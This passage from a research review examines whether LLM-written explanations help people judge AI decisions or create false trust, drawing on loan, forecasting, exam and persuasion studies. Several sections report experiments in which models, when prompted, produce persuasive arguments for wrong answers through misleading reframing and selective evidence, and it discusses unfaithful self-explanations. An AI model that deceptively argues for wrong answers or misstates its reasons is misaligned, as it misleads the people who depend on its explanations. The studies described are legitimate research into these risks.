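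For the last task, the researchers altered the input data so that past consumption looked too low in winter and too high in summer. This made the forecasts wrong, but the SHAP scores and the explanations correctly described how the forecasting model had produced them. The language models called 85% of these bad forecasts reliable when given an explanation, compared with 70% without one.

A faithful explanation can make a bad decision look sound. If a clerk typed 4,000 instead of 40,000 for an applicant's income, the explanation could accurately give low income as the main reason for the refusal, and the loan officer might not suspect an error. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation.

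These results may not hold for people. In every task the language models already had the SHAP scores and could read them as a table, so a prose description added little. Narratives are meant for people who can't read such a table, and in a study by Martens and colleagues, participants identified the main reason for a credit assessment far more often from a narrative than from a SHAP plot. But people may also benefit less than language models, as Hong and Roth found when both had to predict a model's answers. A language model's confidence rating isn't evidence that the text would reassure a person. The loss on unreliable forecasts most needs repeating with human readers, because it would do the most harm if it held for them.

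### Answers that readers cannot check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people on problems that most of them couldn't solve. They gave 125 high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from a highly competitive Indian entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. There were five groups of 25:

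| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, R1's reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it helped people as much overall as arguments on both sides did. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation and lowest, at 40.9%, among those who saw both sides. These figures support a milder conclusion than the one Palod and colleagues draw. They conclude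 that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell the difference.

Showing both sides reduced the acceptance of wrong answers the most, which matters when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 7-point drop could easily be due to chance.

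The participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of R1's reasoning. R1 wrote its reasoning before answering, so the reasoning could have shaped the answer. A different model wrote the one-sided arguments afterwards, so the explanations that participants rated highest for insight could not have influenced the answer.

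R1's reasoning may have helped partly because it was sometimes hard to follow. When people found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers and judged 66.7% correctly. When they found it helpful, they accepted 86.7% and judged 55.8% correctly. Most of the answers with reasoning they found unhelpful were wrong, so confusion was a useful warning. A model that makes the reasoning easier to follow may remove that warning, although the results for the summaries are too uncertain to confirm this.

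### Arguments for wrong answers

The one-sided arguments came from a model that was prompted to explain why an answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong. A narrator gets a similar prompt. It is prompted to explain why the lender refused the loan, but not to point out when the refusal looks like a mistake.

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) told language models to convince an audience of a wrong answer to each of 500 common-sense questions, choosing wrong answers that were almost as good as the right ones. People rated how convincing each wrong answer was before and after reading the model's argument, scoring it 1, 3 or 5. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 for GPT-4, from 3.66 to 3.72 for Claude and from 3.74 to 3.84 for GPT-3.5.

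All three increases are statistically significant, but only GPT-4's is sizeable. GPT-4's increase is hard to interpret, though, because the first ratings were of the same wrong answers and should have been about equal. GPT-4's raters evidently started out more sceptical, so their ratings had more room to rise.

The arguments seldom relied on false statements. In one example, the first sentence described two boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into water, and the second said only that two boys were throwing pebbles into water, which plainly follows from the first. GPT-4 had to argue that the relation was "neutral", so it pointed out that the second sentence leaves out the clothes and the path. That is true, but the question was whether the second sentence follows from the first. Another language model found this kind of reframing in more than 90% of the arguments about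 sentence pairs. In the common-sense questions, the arguments more often selected favourable evidence. Appeals to authority were rare in both.

These models were told to persuade, so the experiment measures what they can do, not how often they do it unprompted. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) used milder prompts in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. They had GPT-3 complete sentences such as "This is FALSE because..." for true and false statements, then selected the best explanations. Each of 1,192 Americans rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true". They then saw the AI's verdict, with or without an explanation, and could revise their ratings. About half of the verdicts were wrong.

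False verdicts changed people's beliefs more when they came with an explanation, and these deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were not necessarily less affected. Explanations were less credible and had a weaker effect when the stated reason, even if true, didn't support the verdict. Readers therefore pay some attention to content, which is evidence against the idea that any text would persuade them.

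The comparison with honest explanations may be less reliable for the trivia statements than for the headlines. In one published example, the explanation labelled deceptive correctly says that an aeroplane's black box is painted bright orange to make it easier to find after a crash, while the one labelled honest wrongly says that the box is black. If the experiment used the same labels, some people counted as deceived had actually learned something true. Danry and colleagues published a later version of the study in 2025.

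### Where explanations helped

The inspectors in the circuit board explanation took part in a real experiment by Senoner and colleagues, which Truss and colleagues cite. Heatmaps raised the inspectors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty and on faultless boards) from 88.6% to 96.3% without slowing them down. An inspector who sees a bright patch on the heatmap can check that part of the board for a missing component, so she doesn't have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

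Other successes gave readers something to check. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but that people relied less on incorrect answers when they saw sources or when the explanations contained inconsistencies. R1's confusing reasoning had a similar effect. Prior knowledge matters too. Participants in the exam experiment who thought they might solve a problem with more time judged 64.0% of answers correctly when they saw arguments on both sides, and 47.4% when they saw only the answer.

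Studies disagree partly because they compare different things. In radiology, doctors made better diagnoses with a language model's explanations than with no language model, but they also received the model's suggestions, which may account for some of the improvement. Marusich and colleagues compared explanations with a prediction alone, which is a harder test. They cite a meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues in which older kinds of explanation, such as feature scores, often had no benefit beyond the prediction. There are exceptions, including a mushroom-picking experiment at an art festival, where explanations improved people's decisions.

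A loan officer has less to check than a factory inspector, because the officer can't yet see whether the applicant will default. The applicant can check more than the officer can, such as whether the late payments listed in the letter are hers. The same explanation may therefore help her find an error but only make the officer more confident.

### Whether tailoring adds to persuasion

A reader may accept an explanation more readily if it fits her well, whether or not the AI's decision is right. The evidence is mixed and comes mostly from advertising and political messages. Among the studies that Marusich and colleagues review, Matz and colleagues, Simchon and colleagues, and Meguellati and colleagues found in 2024 that personalising a message can make it more persuasive. In the same year, Hackenburg and Margetts found that political messages written for a particular reader were no more persuasive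 than general ones when people read a single message.

An explanation of a decision differs from both, because the reader usually wants to know something and isn't expecting a sales pitch. None of the experiments described above compared tailored and general explanations of the same decision, so they can't settle the question, but two of their results bear on it indirectly. In the chart experiment, everyone read the same plain text, and the people with the least experience of such charts gained the most trust. A developer would write a plain version for these people, who are also the least able to notice a mistake in it. The extremely persuasive explanations, however, produced no more reliance than neutral ones, so changing the style doesn't always increase reliance.

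The reader's expertise also affects which explanations seem convincing. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis explained in technical terms, which may impress a lay person while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning. Removing the jargon for a patient could make her less impressed, or more confident that she has understood. To find out, researchers would need to pair tailored and general explanations with both right and wrong decisions, and measure how often people accept each. Tailoring would improve people's judgment if it helped them reject wrong decisions as well as accept right ones.

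### Experiments that vary faithfulness

Most of these experiments vary whether the AI's answer is right or how the explanation is worded, but few vary whether the explanation gives the model's real reasons. Danry and colleagues called an explanation deceptive if it argued for a false verdict, but such an explanation could still be faithful if the model had reached that verdict for the stated reason. Marusich and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4o's reasons had influenced its predictions.

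The placebo explanation in the electricity experiment described the wrong week, so it was unfaithful to the forecast at hand. It did about as well as the real explanation, but the readers were language models. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study of human readers by Manasi Sharma and colleagues, in which people who saw the answers separately rated those with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. Misleading self-explanations are common enough for this to matter. In the tests described earlier, between 6% and 15% of self-explanations misled all five predictors.

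The usual measures would also miss much of the harm that an unfaithful explanation does. Suppose the lender is right to refuse the applicant, but the explanation blames her credit card debt, which the model never considered. A loan officer who agrees with the refusal has decided correctly, so an experiment on officers' accuracy would count this as a success. But the applicant would pay off the card to fix a problem that played no part in the model's decision. The explanation may also harm the officer's later judgment. Truss and colleagues cite evidence that incorrect explanations can teach people faulty reasoning even when the AI's advice is correct, and that people keep using this reasoning after they stop working with the AI.

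### Judging explanations by what people do with them

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether people can act on them, a standard they call actionability. Their opinion paper includes no experiment, but they suggest comparing people who have an explanation with people who don't, and measuring their accuracy, time and effort, and how often they wrongly overrule the AI. For explanations meant to make technical outputs accessible, users would also help judge whether the text lets them spot errors and decide when to ask a person to review the case.

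Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest having the model present arguments and leaving the decision to a human. A medical system, for example, would set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and the doctor would choose. The two-sided arguments in the exam experiment are a small test of this idea, with promising but uncertain results. Herrewijnen and colleagues also suggest using several models to supply different viewpoints, and checking whether the people involved then consider more options before they agree.

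Their condition that an explanation must also be faithful is largely compatible with their advice to treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as accounts of how the model reasoned. How much faithfulness matters depends on what the reader is relying on. A doctor who reads that a patient's fever counts against a diagnosis can check this against the patient and her own medical knowledge, so it hardly matters whether the fever influenced the model. A loan applicant who reads in her refusal letter that late payments led to the decision is relying on a claim about the model itself. Paying on time for a year will get her the loan only if that claim is true, and nothing in the letter lets her check it.
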